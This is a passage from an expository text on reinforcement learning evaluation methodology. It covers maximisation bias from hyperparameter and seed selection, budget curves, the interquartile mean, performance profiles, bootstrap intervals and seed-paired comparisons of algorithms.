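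With two settings the two errors are about the same size, but they grow differently as settings are added. If we add 98 more settings, each with a true mean of 95, the first-round winner scores about 106, which is higher than any setting's true mean. On fresh seeds the winner scores between 95 and 96, because it is now usually one of the 99 worse settings. The first-round figure can keep rising without limit as more settings are added, but the fresh-seed figure can never fall below the true mean of the worst setting. The fresh-seed figure also estimates the score readers would get by copying the published setting, which is often what they want to know.

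Patterson and colleagues add that two-stage results look more certain than they are. A hundred fresh runs in this example would give a 95% interval of about ±2, so a paper might report 93 to 97 for an algorithm that can reach 100. The interval includes the uncertainty about how well the chosen setting performs, but not the uncertainty about which setting is best. The method also discards the first-round runs, which use most of the computing. They still think it is a reasonable place to start, and much better than tuning by hand or reporting the first-round results.

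*The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning* measures how much performance DQN loses on the benchmark's six small tasks when the wrong setting is picked. With ten seeds or fewer per setting, this loss was several times larger when tuning on each task separately than when choosing one setting for all tasks. The paper calls the loss overestimation, but it is a loss of true performance, so running the chosen setting on fresh seeds would not recover it.

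### Repeating the whole search

To see how much the choice itself varies, a researcher could run the entire search again with new seeds. A search over 50 settings with 10 runs each takes 500 runs, and 100 repeats would take 50,000. Patterson and colleagues propose resampling the original 500 instead:

1. For each setting, draw 10 of its 10 runs at random, allowing repeats, and average them.
2. Record the highest of the 50 averages.
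3. Repeat many times, and report the mean and spread of the recorded values.

The spread now includes the uncertainty about which setting is best, so fewer runs per setting may be enough. The suggested number is 10, where a sensitivity study might need 30.

Recording the highest resampled average has been presented as a way to overcome maximisation bias, but it makes the bias worse. In the example with ten equal settings and five runs each, the observed averages vary around 100 with a standard deviation of 4.5. Resampling raises the standard deviation to 6, so the recorded maximum averages about 109 instead of 107. Each resample of five runs leaves out about a third of the originals, and those runs had no influence on which setting won. Scoring the winner on them instead removes the upward bias and keeps the information about the spread.

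### Seeds for tuning and seeds for testing

*Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them* shows how large the gap between tuning scores and scores on new seeds can be with automatic tuning. In one experiment, the researchers tuned 11 hyperparameters of PPO on Acrobot with several search methods, each with a budget of only ten full training runs. The methods included random search and DEHB, an evolutionary method that tests many settings in short runs and continues only the promising ones. The researchers repeated each search five times and tested every winning setting on ten new seeds. Lower scores are better.

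| Seeds per setting while tuning | DEHB, tuning seeds | DEHB, new seeds | Random search, tuning seeds | Random search, new seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71 | 341 | 78 | 137 |
| 3 | 76 | 381 | 88 | 99 |
| 5 | 79 | 465 | 89 | 117 |
| 10 | 156 | 465 | 108 | 100 |

DEHB beat random search in three rows out of four on the tuning seeds, but lost in all four by a wide margin on new seeds. The entries are noisy, with standard deviations of up to 183 across the five searches, but the direction is consistent. One likely reason is that DEHB tries more settings within the same budget and so has more chances to find a lucky one. PB2, a population-based method, showed a similar gap when it tuned SAC on Pendulum using one seed. The score worsened from 78 in tuning to 841 on new seeds.

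Random search improved when tuning used three seeds instead of one, but for most methods, results on new seeds got worse with more than three. According to the paper, this is because averaging over many seeds makes the search harder. With so small a budget, running ten seeds per setting also leaves little room to try different settings.

A paper that scores its own method on tuning seeds and the baselines on new ones gives its method an advantage that readers cannot see. Listing both sets of seeds and using the same test seeds for every method fixes this, but only if the researcher looks at the test results once. Someone who sees a poor test result, adjusts the search and tests again on the same seeds has turned them into tuning seeds.

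### Equal budgets and untuned baselines

A comparison between two algorithms can tolerate some bias if both get the same amount. Patterson and colleagues ask researchers, as a minimum, to try the same number of settings for each algorithm. If one algorithm has one hyperparameter and the other has two, researchers might try six values for the first algorithm and six combinations, made from three values of one hyperparameter and two of the other, for the second. With an automatic tuner, both algorithms should get the same number of search steps, training steps and seeds.

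Researchers can easily break this rule when they compare DQN with a modified version that adds one hyperparameter. They keep DQN's published settings for both methods and tune only the new hyperparameter. In the earlier example, trying ten values with five runs each would make the modified version look about 7 points better even if the modification did nothing.

Trying the same number of settings for each algorithm does not guarantee a fair comparison. Six settings cover one hyperparameter fairly well but two only thinly. The same search also inflates the result of a noisier algorithm more. If its runs have a standard deviation of 20 instead of 10, the best of ten equally good settings looks 14 points better than it is, instead of 7. The chosen settings therefore also need to be evaluated on fresh seeds.

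An untuned baseline is the most extreme case of an unequal tuning budget. In an example from Patterson and colleagues, a simple Q-learning agent with a neural network appears far better than DQN on Lunar Lander, but the DQN came from a public code library with default settings tuned for another task. Once retuned for Lunar Lander, DQN went from failing to performing very well. Because researchers know their own algorithm better than any baseline and have spent months on it, Patterson and colleagues suggest deliberately erring in the baseline's favour. They also suggest comparing on tasks where the baseline's inventors reported good results, since the inventors had every reason to tune it well.

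Published baselines are not always well tuned, even on standard tasks. *Reproducibility of Benchmarked Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks for Continuous Control* (Islam, Gomrokchi and colleagues, 2017) varied the hyperparameters of TRPO and DDPG one at a time on Hopper and Half-Cheetah, with five runs each. The largest network tried clearly did best on Half-Cheetah, but two papers that used these algorithms as baselines had used a different network. One paper reported a DDPG score of 7,490 on Half-Cheetah and another reported 6,614, while Islam and colleagues got no higher than 4,461 on the same measure after much longer training. A new method that scored 6,000 would beat only the lowest of these three scores.

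Ablations, which remove one component of an algorithm to see how much it contributes, have the same weakness. Researchers usually tune the other hyperparameters with the component in place. If they remove it without retuning, the drop in performance also reflects hyperparameters that no longer suit the algorithm, which tends to exaggerate the component's value.

Baselines can be tuned properly with relatively few training runs. *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them* used DEHB, a tuning method, with 64 training runs to tune an algorithm called IDAAC on three video games. IDAAC's developers had used 810. DEHB's settings ranked slightly ahead of theirs, with an average rank of 1.0 against 1.3. Three games are a small sample, but the result weakens the argument that tuning baselines takes too much compute.

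### Plotting the score against the tuning budget

Even with equal budgets, the winner can depend on how large the budget is. Card, Schwartz and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, propose a curve that shows this. The horizontal axis is the number n of randomly chosen settings a researcher tries, and the vertical axis is the expected score of the best one. One random search with N settings provides the data for the whole curve. Let F(v) be the share of the N scores that are v or lower, and F(v⁻) the share strictly below v. The chance that all n tries score v or lower is F(v)ⁿ, so the expected best is

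Σ v · (F(v)ⁿ − F(v⁻)ⁿ),

summed over the different scores v.

The previous section gave scores for algorithms A and B at nine step sizes, with two versions of B's scores, one with a broad peak and one with a sharp peak. The table below gives the expected best score when a researcher tries n of the nine step sizes.

| Step sizes tried | 1 | 2 | 5 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 87.3 | 88.5 | 89.5 | 89.9 | 90 |
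| B, broad peak | 76.8 | 91.1 | 94.5 | 94.9 | 95 |
| B, sharp peak | 43.7 | 56.6 | 78.1 | 91.1 | 95 |

A paper that reported only the last column would show no difference between the two versions of B, even though B overtakes A at two tries with the broad peak and at eight with the sharp peak.

Card and colleagues found a similar crossing when they compared two sentence-sentiment classifiers, with 50 random settings each. Logistic regression, a simple statistical model, had the higher expected score with up to 10 settings, and a neural network was better with more.

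The formula allows the same setting to be drawn twice. *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* (Tang, Lee and colleagues, 2020) proves that this makes its estimate too low on average for every n above 1, except in trivial cases. For the sharp-peaked B and n = 9, the formula gives about 82 instead of the 95 in the table, and A appears to stay ahead throughout. Tang and colleagues found a real example in which the bias reversed the order of two text classifiers near the end of the curve. They offer an unbiased version, which averages the best score over all sets of n different settings, as in the table. They also found that, with 50 settings, 95% bootstrap intervals for the expected best score contained the true value only about 70% of the time by n = 20, because a resample can never include a score better than the best one observed.

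Some researchers still defend the biased formula. *Showing Your Offline Reinforcement Learning Work* (Kurenkov and Kolesnikov, 2021) cites a later comparison of several estimators, by some of the formula's creators, which found that the original had the lowest average squared error and led to the fewest wrong conclusions. An estimate that is always slightly low can be closer to the truth than one that is right on average but varies widely.

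### Budget curves in offline reinforcement learning

Kurenkov and Kolesnikov brought these curves to offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from a fixed set of recorded experience without acting in the environment. Researchers use it when acting is costly or dangerous. This makes tuning awkward, because finding the best trained policy requires the trials the method is meant to avoid. Many papers still reported the best policy after unlimited testing.

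One paper reanalysed another group's published results to estimate how well the best policy would perform if a user could test only B randomly chosen policies. The results include returns on Hopper for behavioural cloning, which imitates the recorded actions, and for two offline algorithms, CQL and PLAS.

| Algorithm | Settings tried | B = 1 | B = 3 | B = 15 | Best of all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
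| Behavioural cloning | 3 | 1,794 | 2,179 | – | 2,179 |
| CQL | 30 | 1,773 | 2,072 | 2,603 | 2,832 |
| PLAS | 15 | 1,475 | 1,996 | 2,507 | 2,507 |

A paper would normally report the last column, where CQL beats behavioural cloning by 653, but a user who could test only three policies would do better with behavioural cloning. In that column CQL also leads PLAS by 325, but CQL had twice as many tries. With 15 policies each, CQL leads by 96.

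Jackson, Berdica and colleagues (2025), in *A Clean Slate for Offline RL*, made the test more realistic. Earlier curves assumed that testing a policy reveals its true average return, whereas a real user sees one noisy episode at a time. They counted the budget in episodes and simulated a user who spreads them over several policies:

1. Fix a range for each hyperparameter that stays the same for every dataset, and treat the range as part of the method.
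2. Draw settings at random, train 20 policies, and record many episodes from each.
3. Pick 8 of the 20 policies at random and let a bandit algorithm, a standard rule for dividing trials among uncertain options, choose which policy to test next. Each test draws one recorded episode.
4. After each test, note which policy currently looks best and record its true average return.
5. Repeat 500 times and plot the average.

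Step 4 removes the maximisation bias because the curve shows the chosen policy's true performance, whereas a curve of expected best scores includes any luck in the measured scores.

Some of the resulting curves dipped, so a little more testing led to a worse choice. Jackson and colleagues traced this to what they call distractor policies, which have a lower average return but a higher maximum. For example, a steady policy might score 80 in every episode, while each of four distractors scores 100 half the time and 40 otherwise, for an average of 70. A user who has tested only the steady policy gets 80. After one episode of the first distractor, the user prefers it half the time, and the expected return falls to 75. After one episode of each distractor, there is a 94% chance that at least one has scored 100, and the expected return is below 71. The expected return recovers only when the user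 has seen enough episodes to learn the averages.

In a comparison of ten existing algorithms on nine datasets, none was best everywhere. ReBRAC was best at some budget on five datasets and IQL on four. On datasets other than simulated locomotion, three algorithms that learn a model of the environment never ranked above sixth and did not beat behavioural cloning. Most of the ten algorithms had been published with results on only two families of tasks.

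Jackson and colleagues then combined parts of ReBRAC and IQL into a new method, which did better than ReBRAC at every budget on six of the nine datasets. They had picked ReBRAC and IQL because those two did best on the nine datasets, and they tested the combination on the same nine. The protocol accounts for hyperparameter tuning but not for this choice of design, so results on new datasets would be stronger evidence.

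### Choosing the best runs

Searching over random seeds produces the largest possible bias for a search of its size, because the seeds differ only by luck. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of 30 single runs lies about 2 standard deviations above the mean. A researcher who trains 30 agents and averages the best 5 gets a result about 1.45 standard deviations too high. Those 5 runs also look unusually consistent, spanning about 1 standard deviation from lowest to highest, compared with about 2.3 for five unselected runs.

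Islam and colleagues noted that several code bases had routines for finding the best seed, and gave as an example a script in rllab, a library that many researchers used for baselines. The script shows that the practice was easy and familiar enough for someone to write an example of it, but not which published results, if any, relied on it.

They then tested how much a researcher could gain from seeds alone by splitting ten TRPO runs into two groups of five. The Half-Cheetah split is probably the same one that Henderson and colleagues reported, since the p-values are identical and the papers share authors, so the two results should count as one piece of evidence. On Hopper, the groups did not differ significantly (p = 0.18).

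### Replicating Soft Actor-Critic on Half-Cheetah

Patterson and colleagues looked at how such choices might affect a well-known result. The 2018 paper that introduced SAC showed SAC well ahead of DDPG on Half-Cheetah, with learning curves averaged over five runs and a band from the lowest run to the highest. Patterson and colleagues tried to reproduce the comparison with 30 runs.

For SAC, they used the original code and the published settings. The paper did not list DDPG's settings, so they relied on hints its developers had left in a discussion on the code's website. They used rllab's DDPG with its default settings, but matched the batch size, network and memory size to SAC's. It was also unclear which of two versions of the environment code the original experiment had used for DDPG, and one seemed to have the cutoff bug mentioned earlier, so they ran DDPG with both. If the original experiment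 used the faulty version, DDPG may have been at a serious disadvantage.

In the first attempt, SAC's average was lower than the published one and its band was wider. The code contained three features the paper did not mention. Two could not have affected the type of policy used here. The third made the agent choose actions completely at random for the first 10,000 steps, as an exploration phase. With this phase switched on, SAC's average closely matched the published one, but the band was still wider.

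For the last attempt, they kept the best 5 of their 30 runs for each agent. They called this bad practice and did it only for the replication. The average and the band then came much closer to the published figure, and SAC with the exploration phase matched it best.

The match does not prove that the original researchers selected seeds. A band from the lowest to the highest score gets wider with more runs. If scores follow a bell curve, 30 runs span about 4.1 standard deviations on average and 5 runs about 2.3, so five unselected runs would also have produced a narrower band than the replication. They could also have scored well by chance, and the exploration phase alone had already accounted for most of the gap in the averages. A fairer check would be to draw many random sets of five from the 30 runs and count how many resemble the published figure. If few did, selection would become more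 plausible, although differences in software versions could still be the cause.

The final experiment gives stronger evidence because it does not depend on what happened in 2018. Patterson and colleagues gave DDPG tuned settings from a public library and the simpler Gaussian exploration noise. They ran both DDPG and SAC 30 times with the exploration phase and 30 times without it. Tuned DDPG did much better than in the original paper. Without the exploration phase, it was competitive with SAC and probably better. The phase improved both algorithms considerably.

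The tuning of the baseline and a feature the paper never mentioned therefore both had a large effect on the result. The original researchers could not have known about the advantage of Gaussian noise, since the paper that reported it came out at about the same time. The replication covers one task, so it does not overturn the general case for SAC, but it does show that the original figure was not good evidence of SAC's advantage on this task.

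### Failed runs

Leaving out bad runs has the same effect as choosing good ones. Sometimes a network's weights grow without limit and the program crashes or returns meaningless numbers, and researchers may be tempted to delete that run or restart it with a new seed. If eight of ten runs score 90 and two diverge, the average is 90 without the failed runs and 72 if they count as 0. Restarting until ten runs succeed also gives 90, and readers see ten complete runs with no sign of the one-in-five failure rate.

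Patterson and colleagues mention that laboratories exclude rats that perform badly in mazes, but biologists have identified genes that cause poor performance on particular tasks. No comparable knowledge justifies excluding a learning agent. They advise finding out why the run diverged. The step size might have been too large, which is a fact about the algorithm, or the agent might have learned so well that it broke the simulator. Whatever the cause, a paper can state how many runs failed and include them in the average, at the lowest possible score if the task has one.

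### The best checkpoint

An experimenter can also choose among copies of the agent saved during a single run. Reporting the highest point of a learning curve adds maximisation bias from picking the best moment to the bias from picking the best settings. If an agent's true average score stays at 100, and 200 separate evaluations each have a standard deviation of 10, its best evaluation will be about 127.

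More runs do not correct this if the researcher takes each run's peak and then averages the peaks, because every peak is too high by about the same amount. Five runs would still give 127. Averaging the five curves first and then taking the highest point gives about 112. A paper that reports a "maximum average return" should specify whether it averaged the curves or took the maximum first.

Islam and colleagues report both the average return and the maximum average return for the algorithms they tested. For TRPO on Hopper after 500 training iterations, the average was 2,021 and the maximum 3,229. DDPG on Hopper reached its maximum of 1,642 within the first 500 iterations and did not exceed it in the next 4,500, while its average stayed between about 790 and 880. They found that many papers gave only the maximum. Published figures for DDPG on Hopper included maxima of 2,604 and 3,296 and, from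 the one source that gave an average, 267. Differences in settings and training length explain part of that range, but the figures can't be compared directly because they use different measures.

Keeping the best checkpoint is sometimes right. A team that trains a game-playing agent in a simulator will release its best copy, not its last one, so that copy's performance is a legitimate result. The team must retest that copy on new episodes, for the same reason that a chosen setting needs new seeds, and include the test episodes in the total number of episodes it reports. The retested score shows what a run can produce when someone can evaluate checkpoints along the way. If nobody can, the last checkpoint, or better, the average over the final stretch of training, shows what a user will get.

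## Reducing curves to summary numbers and comparing algorithms

Picking the best of 50 parameter settings, testing whether two algorithms differ, and filling in a table of 26 games all require reducing each run to a number. When two learning curves cross, the choice of summary number can determine which algorithm ranks higher. Authors should therefore choose one that fits the research question before they see the results.

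### Three numbers from one curve

The usual summary numbers are the area under the curve, the final performance and the number of steps to reach a threshold. The table gives several versions of each for algorithms A and B from the first section, whose curves have five points each.

| Summary | Algorithm A | Algorithm B |
|---|---|---|
| Average over training | 80.6 | 48 |
| Last point | 90 | 95 |
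| Average of the last two points | 89 | 85 |
| Share of training needed to reach 70 | 40% | 80% |
| Share of training needed to reach 92 | never | 100% |

A does better in three rows and B in two, so a researcher who favoured either algorithm could find a summary to support it. Patterson and colleagues encourage looking at several measures while exploring, then advise fixing the measure and running the final comparison on additional or different environments.

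The average over training favors fast learning, but it doesn't capture the shape of the curve. An agent that scored 80.6 throughout training would tie with A, and so would one with the same average that started at 100 and slowly got worse.

Final performance doesn't show how long the agent took to reach it, and it depends on how much of the end of the curve is included. Patterson and colleagues suggest averaging over the last 10% of training, and *Stackelberg Coupling of Online Representation Learning and Reinforcement Learning* (2025) computes that average for each run before combining runs. A wider window can include points where the agent is still learning, which is why B loses its lead when the window covers the last two points.

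A run's last checkpoint is a noisy measure. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) measured how much each run's test return varied over its last 20 checkpoints. For two DQN variants on two tasks, the typical standard deviation was between 5.1 and 21.0 points, compared with at most 0.6 for the paper's own method. When every run was scored by its last checkpoint alone, that method still beat the DQN baseline, but DQN's scores varied more across seeds.

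The number of steps an agent takes to reach a threshold score measures learning speed directly, if researchers know what score is reasonable. A lucky episode can cross the threshold long before the agent has learned anything, so Patterson and colleagues suggest requiring, say, three consecutive results above it. They admit that three has no theoretical basis, and that a much larger number would start to measure stability instead of speed. Runs that never reach the threshold also complicate the average. If eight of ten runs reach it after 100,000 steps and two never do, the average over the successful runs is 100,000 steps, but readers also need to know that a fifth of the runs failed.

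Some applications need other summary numbers. For an agent that lands a helicopter, Patterson and colleagues would report the worst result in the final phase, since one crash matters more than a slightly better average. To measure stability, they would count how often an agent drops below the threshold after reaching it.

### Do readers need the curve as well?

Jordan and colleagues object that a learning curve does not directly show the quantity an author uses to compare algorithms. If that quantity is the average over training, readers have to estimate the area under each curve by eye. In a plot of A and B, readers look at the right-hand edge, where B is higher. Jordan and colleagues would instead plot the quantity for all runs in sorted order, as in their study of 11 algorithms.

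This argument supports reporting the number and its interval, but it is a weak reason to drop the curve. Sorted averages don't show whether an agent collapsed or learned slowly. Jordan and colleagues accept that the curve may be informative about some aspects of performance. Patterson and colleagues would give readers the summary and put the curves, even one for every run, in a supplement, which takes almost no extra work because the runs already exist.

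### Putting tasks on one scale

Averaging over games requires a common scale, because a good score is 21 in Pong and many thousands in other games. Atari researchers mostly use the human-normalised score,

(agent's score − random play) / (human tester's score − random play).

If random play scores 100 and the human tester scores 1,100, an agent that scores 600 has a normalised score of 0.5. If the tester had scored only 110, the same agent's normalised score would be 50. Games that the tester played poorly can therefore dominate an average. The algorithms M-IQN and DreamerV2 have normalised scores above 50 on James Bond. This one game adds about 0.9 to a mean over 55 games, nearly as much as human-level play on all 55 would.

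Dividing by another algorithm's score is riskier. Suppose X scores 10 and 40 on two tasks and Y scores 20 on both. Dividing Y's scores by X's gives 2 and 0.5, with a mean of 1.25, so Y looks 25% better. Dividing X's scores by Y's gives 0.5 and 2, so X looks 25% better. Jordan and colleagues point out that the geometric mean removes this contradiction, since it is 1 both ways. On any linear scale, though, a rise from 0.8 to 0.89 still counts the same as one from 0.9 to 0.99, although the second may be much harder. Their own method avoids this problem by replacing each score with the share of a reference algorithm's runs that it beats.

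Where the worst and best possible returns are known, Patterson and colleagues suggest rescaling scores to the range between them, so that the reference points don't depend on how well a particular person or program played.

### Mean, median and interquartile mean

With M tasks and N runs per task, the mean is the average of all M × N normalised scores. The median that Atari papers report is usually the median of the M task averages. One extreme game can dominate the mean, while the median can stay the same even if the scores on nearly half the games drop to zero.

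*Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer et al., 2021) recommends the interquartile mean (IQM) instead. The IQM pools all the scores, discards the lowest and highest quarters, and averages the rest. For the scores 0, 0, 70, 72, 74, 76, 78 and 80, it discards both zeros, 78 and 80, and averages the other four to get 73, while the plain mean is 56.25. An algorithm that fails in a quarter of its runs can therefore get the same IQM as one that never fails.

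The table compares these eight runs with two variations. In one, the two failed runs score 69, and in the other, the run that scored 70 also fails. The optimality gap, which Agarwal and colleagues also recommend, is the average shortfall below a target, here 75, where runs above the target have a shortfall of zero.

| Summary | No failures | Two failures | Three failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 73.5 | 56.25 | 47.5 |
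| Median of the runs | 73 | 73 | 73 |
| Interquartile mean | 73 | 73 | 55.5 |
| Optimality gap | 2.6 | 19.9 | 28.6 |
| Share of runs above 50 | 100% | 75% | 62.5% |

Failed runs affect the IQM only when they make up more than a quarter of all runs. When scores are tied, the IQM also depends on how it is defined. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026) averages every score between the two quartiles, including scores equal to a quartile. With three failures, the lower quartile is 0, so this rule includes all three zeros, and the IQM is 37 instead of 55.5.

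Patterson and colleagues warn against using the IQM just to get by with fewer runs. On a single task, it removes the rare failures they found in DQN. They find it much more sensible across a collection of tasks, which they say is the use its creators intended. Some Atari games are nearly trivial and others nearly impossible, and trimming keeps both from distorting a comparison.

Trimming can hide improvements even when the IQM is computed across tasks. With 26 games and five runs each, the IQM discards roughly the 32 lowest scores, which could include every run on the six hardest games. An algorithm could then improve a great deal on those games without raising its IQM, as long as they remained its lowest-scoring games.

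In *SUN* (2026), a paper on exploration, the IQM hid failed seeds. One version of the paper's method ranked second by IQM but fifth by median for how much of each environment the agent covered. That version collapsed on some seeds of the two hardest mazes, which lowered the averages for those mazes and therefore the median, but the IQM discarded the failed seeds. A weak but stable rival method ranked higher by median than by IQM.

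### Performance profiles and the probability of improvement

Agarwal and colleagues' answer to hidden failures is to show the whole distribution next to the IQM. A performance profile plots, for each score τ, the share of runs that score above τ. With several tasks, it averages the share over them:

(1/M) Σₘ (share of runs on task m that score above τ).

For the eight scores with two failures, the profile starts at 75% because of the failures, stays there until τ reaches 70, and falls to zero at 80. A profile crosses 50% at the median run's score, and if no scores are negative, the area under it equals the mean. A single outlier run can move the profile by at most 1/(MN) at any point. The profile is essentially Jordan and colleagues' plot of sorted runs turned on its side.

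If one algorithm's profile is never below another's and is above it somewhere, the first algorithm is at least as good at every level and better at some. Agarwal and colleagues rarely saw this on large benchmarks, where profiles tend to cross. For example, IQN had a larger share of runs than Rainbow above every level beyond twice human performance, but a smaller share above lower levels. When profiles cross, readers have to decide which levels matter to them.

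The probability of improvement is the chance that a random run of algorithm X beats a random run of algorithm Y on the same task, averaged over tasks. The estimate for one task is the share of all pairs of runs, one from X and one from Y, in which X wins, with a tie counted as half a win. In the earlier example where B's runs scored 99, 99, 99, 99 and 79 and A's were all close to 90, B's probability of improvement is 80%. The measure does not include the size of the gain, so if runs don't vary, an algorithm that is 1% better than its rival on every task scores 100%, the same as one that is twice as good.

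### What a hundred runs per game did to published results

Agarwal and colleagues reran five algorithms on the Atari 100K benchmark to find out how reliable published comparisons were. DER and OTR are versions of Rainbow retuned for short training, while DrQ, CURL and SPR add techniques for learning more from each image. Most earlier papers on this benchmark had used three or five runs per game. Agarwal and colleagues trained each algorithm 100 times on each of the 26 games, 13,000 runs in all, and scored each run by its average return over 100 test episodes after training.

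A program then simulated smaller studies by drawing N of the 100 runs for each game with replacement, computing the median score over games, and repeating this 100,000 times. The medians varied so much that many published values severely overstated or understated the average result. DER may be better than OTR, although the published medians suggested the reverse.

The sample median is also biased. Suppose an algorithm always scores 0 on one game and 0.1 on another, and scores 0 or 1 with equal chance on a third. Its true averages are 0, 0.1 and 0.5, so the true median is 0.1. With one run per game, the observed median is 0 half the time and 0.1 otherwise, or 0.05 on average. For SPR, the expected medians with five runs and with 100 runs differed by 0.03, more than a third of SPR's average advantage over DrQ. The size and direction of the bias depended on the algorithm, so it does not cancel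 out when algorithms are compared.

Agarwal and colleagues also tested how many runs it takes to detect a known improvement. They compared two sets of SPR runs after raising the scores in one set by a fixed percentage. With medians, detecting a 25% improvement took 25 runs per game, and detecting a 10% improvement took 100. When they left both sets unchanged, even 100 runs could show a difference of 20%. The IQM needed far fewer runs because it averages the middle half of the scores, whereas the median depends on only one or two task averages.

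Differences in protocol also distorted comparisons. CURL's reported scores came from a procedure that involved taking a maximum over evaluations, which inflates results for the reasons given in the previous section. Earlier comparisons had put CURL ahead of DER, but when Agarwal and colleagues scored DER with the same procedure, it came out far above CURL's published results. The same change in protocol accounted for much of the reported advantage of another algorithm, SUNRISE.

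### The stratified bootstrap

Few laboratories can afford 100 runs per game, so Agarwal and colleagues propose a confidence interval for the aggregate score that works with few runs. The stratified bootstrap has four steps:

1. For each task separately, draw N of its N runs at random, allowing repeats.
2. Compute the aggregate, such as the IQM, from all the drawn scores.
3. Repeat thousands of times.
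4. Report the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the results.

On one task with three runs, there are only ten different resamples if order doesn't matter, so the bootstrap interval is crude. With 26 tasks resampled independently, there are 10²⁶. Agarwal and colleagues checked the method by drawing 10,000 smaller sets from 200 runs of DER and counting how often the interval contained the value from all 200. Ten runs per game gave good intervals for both the median and the IQM, and those for the IQM were much narrower. With three runs, the intervals were too narrow.

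Jordan and colleagues got worse results from the bootstrap. Intervals that should have failed 5% of the time failed 11.2% of the time with ten runs per algorithm and task, 8.4% with 100 and 5.7% with 1,000. But their test was harder, because their aggregate uses weights that also have to be estimated from the data, and the intervals had to be right for every algorithm at once. Neither result shows that the bootstrap is safe for an arbitrary aggregate with five runs.

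The resampling keeps the tasks fixed, so the interval covers variation from new seeds on the same games but not uncertainty about how the algorithm would do on other games.

### Earlier claims under the new statistics

Agarwal and colleagues applied these tools to three other sets of published results, mostly with the original researchers' own runs.

- **Atari at 200 million frames.** M-IQN's creators had claimed a higher median than a standard implementation of Rainbow, but the two intervals overlapped heavily. Researchers considered C51 substantially better than DQN, yet its interval overlapped a lot with that of a DQN trained with a newer optimiser. The order of the algorithms also changed with the choice of median, IQM or optimality gap.
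- **DeepMind Control Suite.** On six simulated control tasks, most algorithms did not consistently rank above the ones they claimed to improve on. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that many of the reported improvements were spurious.
- **Procgen.** On these 16 video games, the probability that a new algorithm beat the one it claimed to improve on was often only 50–70%. For UCB-DrAC against PLR, it was 40–50%. Papers usually reported the mean of scores divided by PPO's, which depended heavily on a few games.

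Overlapping intervals do not show that two algorithms are equally good, and Agarwal and colleagues say that a proper comparison needs an interval for the difference. A 60% probability of improvement does not mean that the improvement is doubtful, because the gain can be certain but small compared with the variation between runs. The evidence is strongest for the Atari 100K results, where 100 fresh runs per game show how far the published numbers could be off.

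### How widely researchers use these methods by 2026

Agarwal and colleagues released their tools as a software library, rliable. Agarwal and Castro (2021) introduced it on Google's research blog in *RLiable*, warning that evaluation standards at the time might give a false sense of fast progress. The methods have since become common. Tanaka and Mahmood criticise how researchers use the bootstrapped IQM interval, but call it one of the most popular measures of uncertainty in the field. *CIG* (2026), a paper on exploration, reports the interval from five seeds and describes it in a publication checklist as the "community accepted way" to get statistically significant results.

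Papers use the IQM in different ways. *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* uses it as the headline number on Atari 100K and adds a performance profile. The aggregate does not show that the paper's method beat BBF on 15 of the 26 games. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) tests agents on modified Atari games and first averages over each game's modifications, so that games with more variants don't count for more. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* adopts the IQM and the optimality gap as standard practice, but finds that the algorithm that looks best depends materially on the metric, the data and the tuning budget.

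*Stackelberg Coupling of Online Representation Learning and Reinforcement Learning* applies the IQM to the runs at every step of a learning curve. Patterson and colleagues' warning applies most to this use. With five runs on one task, a 25% trim typically drops the best and the worst and averages the other three, so the curve leaves out a single failed run. The trim can also drop different runs at different steps.

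Teaching materials have adopted these methods only in part. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends the IQM, performance profiles and rliable, but its sample code computes the plain mean plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. With five seeds, a 95% interval needs a multiplier of 2.776, so the code's interval would contain the true mean only about 88% of the time, even if scores were normally distributed.

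Tanaka and Mahmood complain that papers report an interval around an aggregate instead of how much runs vary within a task. Performance profiles would show this variation if authors drew one per algorithm for each task, but comparing two algorithms on 59 tasks would take 118 curves. Tanaka and Mahmood prefer a single percentile range for each algorithm on each task.

### Comparing two algorithms seed by seed

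Checking whether two algorithms' confidence intervals overlap is the simplest way to compare them, but it misses many real differences. Patterson and colleagues recommend pairing the runs, so that both algorithms face the same random start states and other chance events under each seed, and then analysing the differences within each pair.

| Seed | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
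| New method | 62 | 48 | 75 | 55 | 70 | 62 |
| Baseline | 58 | 45 | 70 | 52 | 65 | 58 |
| Difference | 4 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 5 | 4 |

Student's formula gives 95% intervals of about 48 to 76 for the new method and 46 to 70 for the baseline, which overlap heavily. The interval for the average difference is 2.8 to 5.2, which excludes zero. Some seeds were hard for both algorithms, and subtracting scores from the same seed removes that shared variation. The probability of improvement, which compares all 25 pairs of runs and not just those with matching seeds, is only 62%.

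A difference curve applies the same idea at every step of training. Patterson and colleagues compare DQN and EQRC on Mountain Car using both ordinary learning curves, which look nearly identical in early learning, and a difference curve. The difference curve shows DQN's return minus EQRC's with a confidence band, and the difference is significant wherever the band excludes zero. This plot has one line instead of two, but it doesn't show how well either algorithm did, so Patterson and colleagues suggest that both plots may be worth including.

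The 95% band on the difference between two algorithms applies to each step separately. If the algorithms were identical, the band would still exclude zero at about 5 of every 100 points on average. Because neighbouring points are similar, these points would tend to form a continuous stretch that looks like a real effect. A claim about the whole run needs a summary measure, chosen beforehand, that gives one number per run.

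Pairing runs by seed can also fail if the program draws all its random numbers from a single generator. For example, if one agent has an extra output on its neural network, setting up that network uses more random numbers, so the generator is in a different state when the program picks the first start position. The two agents then begin in different places even though they share a seed. Patterson and colleagues recommend separate generators for the agent and the environment. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* follows this approach for its deep agents, which get a separate stream of random numbers for their starting weights, and averages the differences over 50 paired seeds.

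How much pairing helps depends on the correlation ρ between the two algorithms' scores on the same seed, since the variance of the difference is

σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂.

Pairing gains nothing if ρ is zero. Two deep agents soon choose different actions and see different data, so ρ may well be small, and the near-perfect correlation in the example is unusual. The author can calculate ρ from the results.

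### The size of a difference

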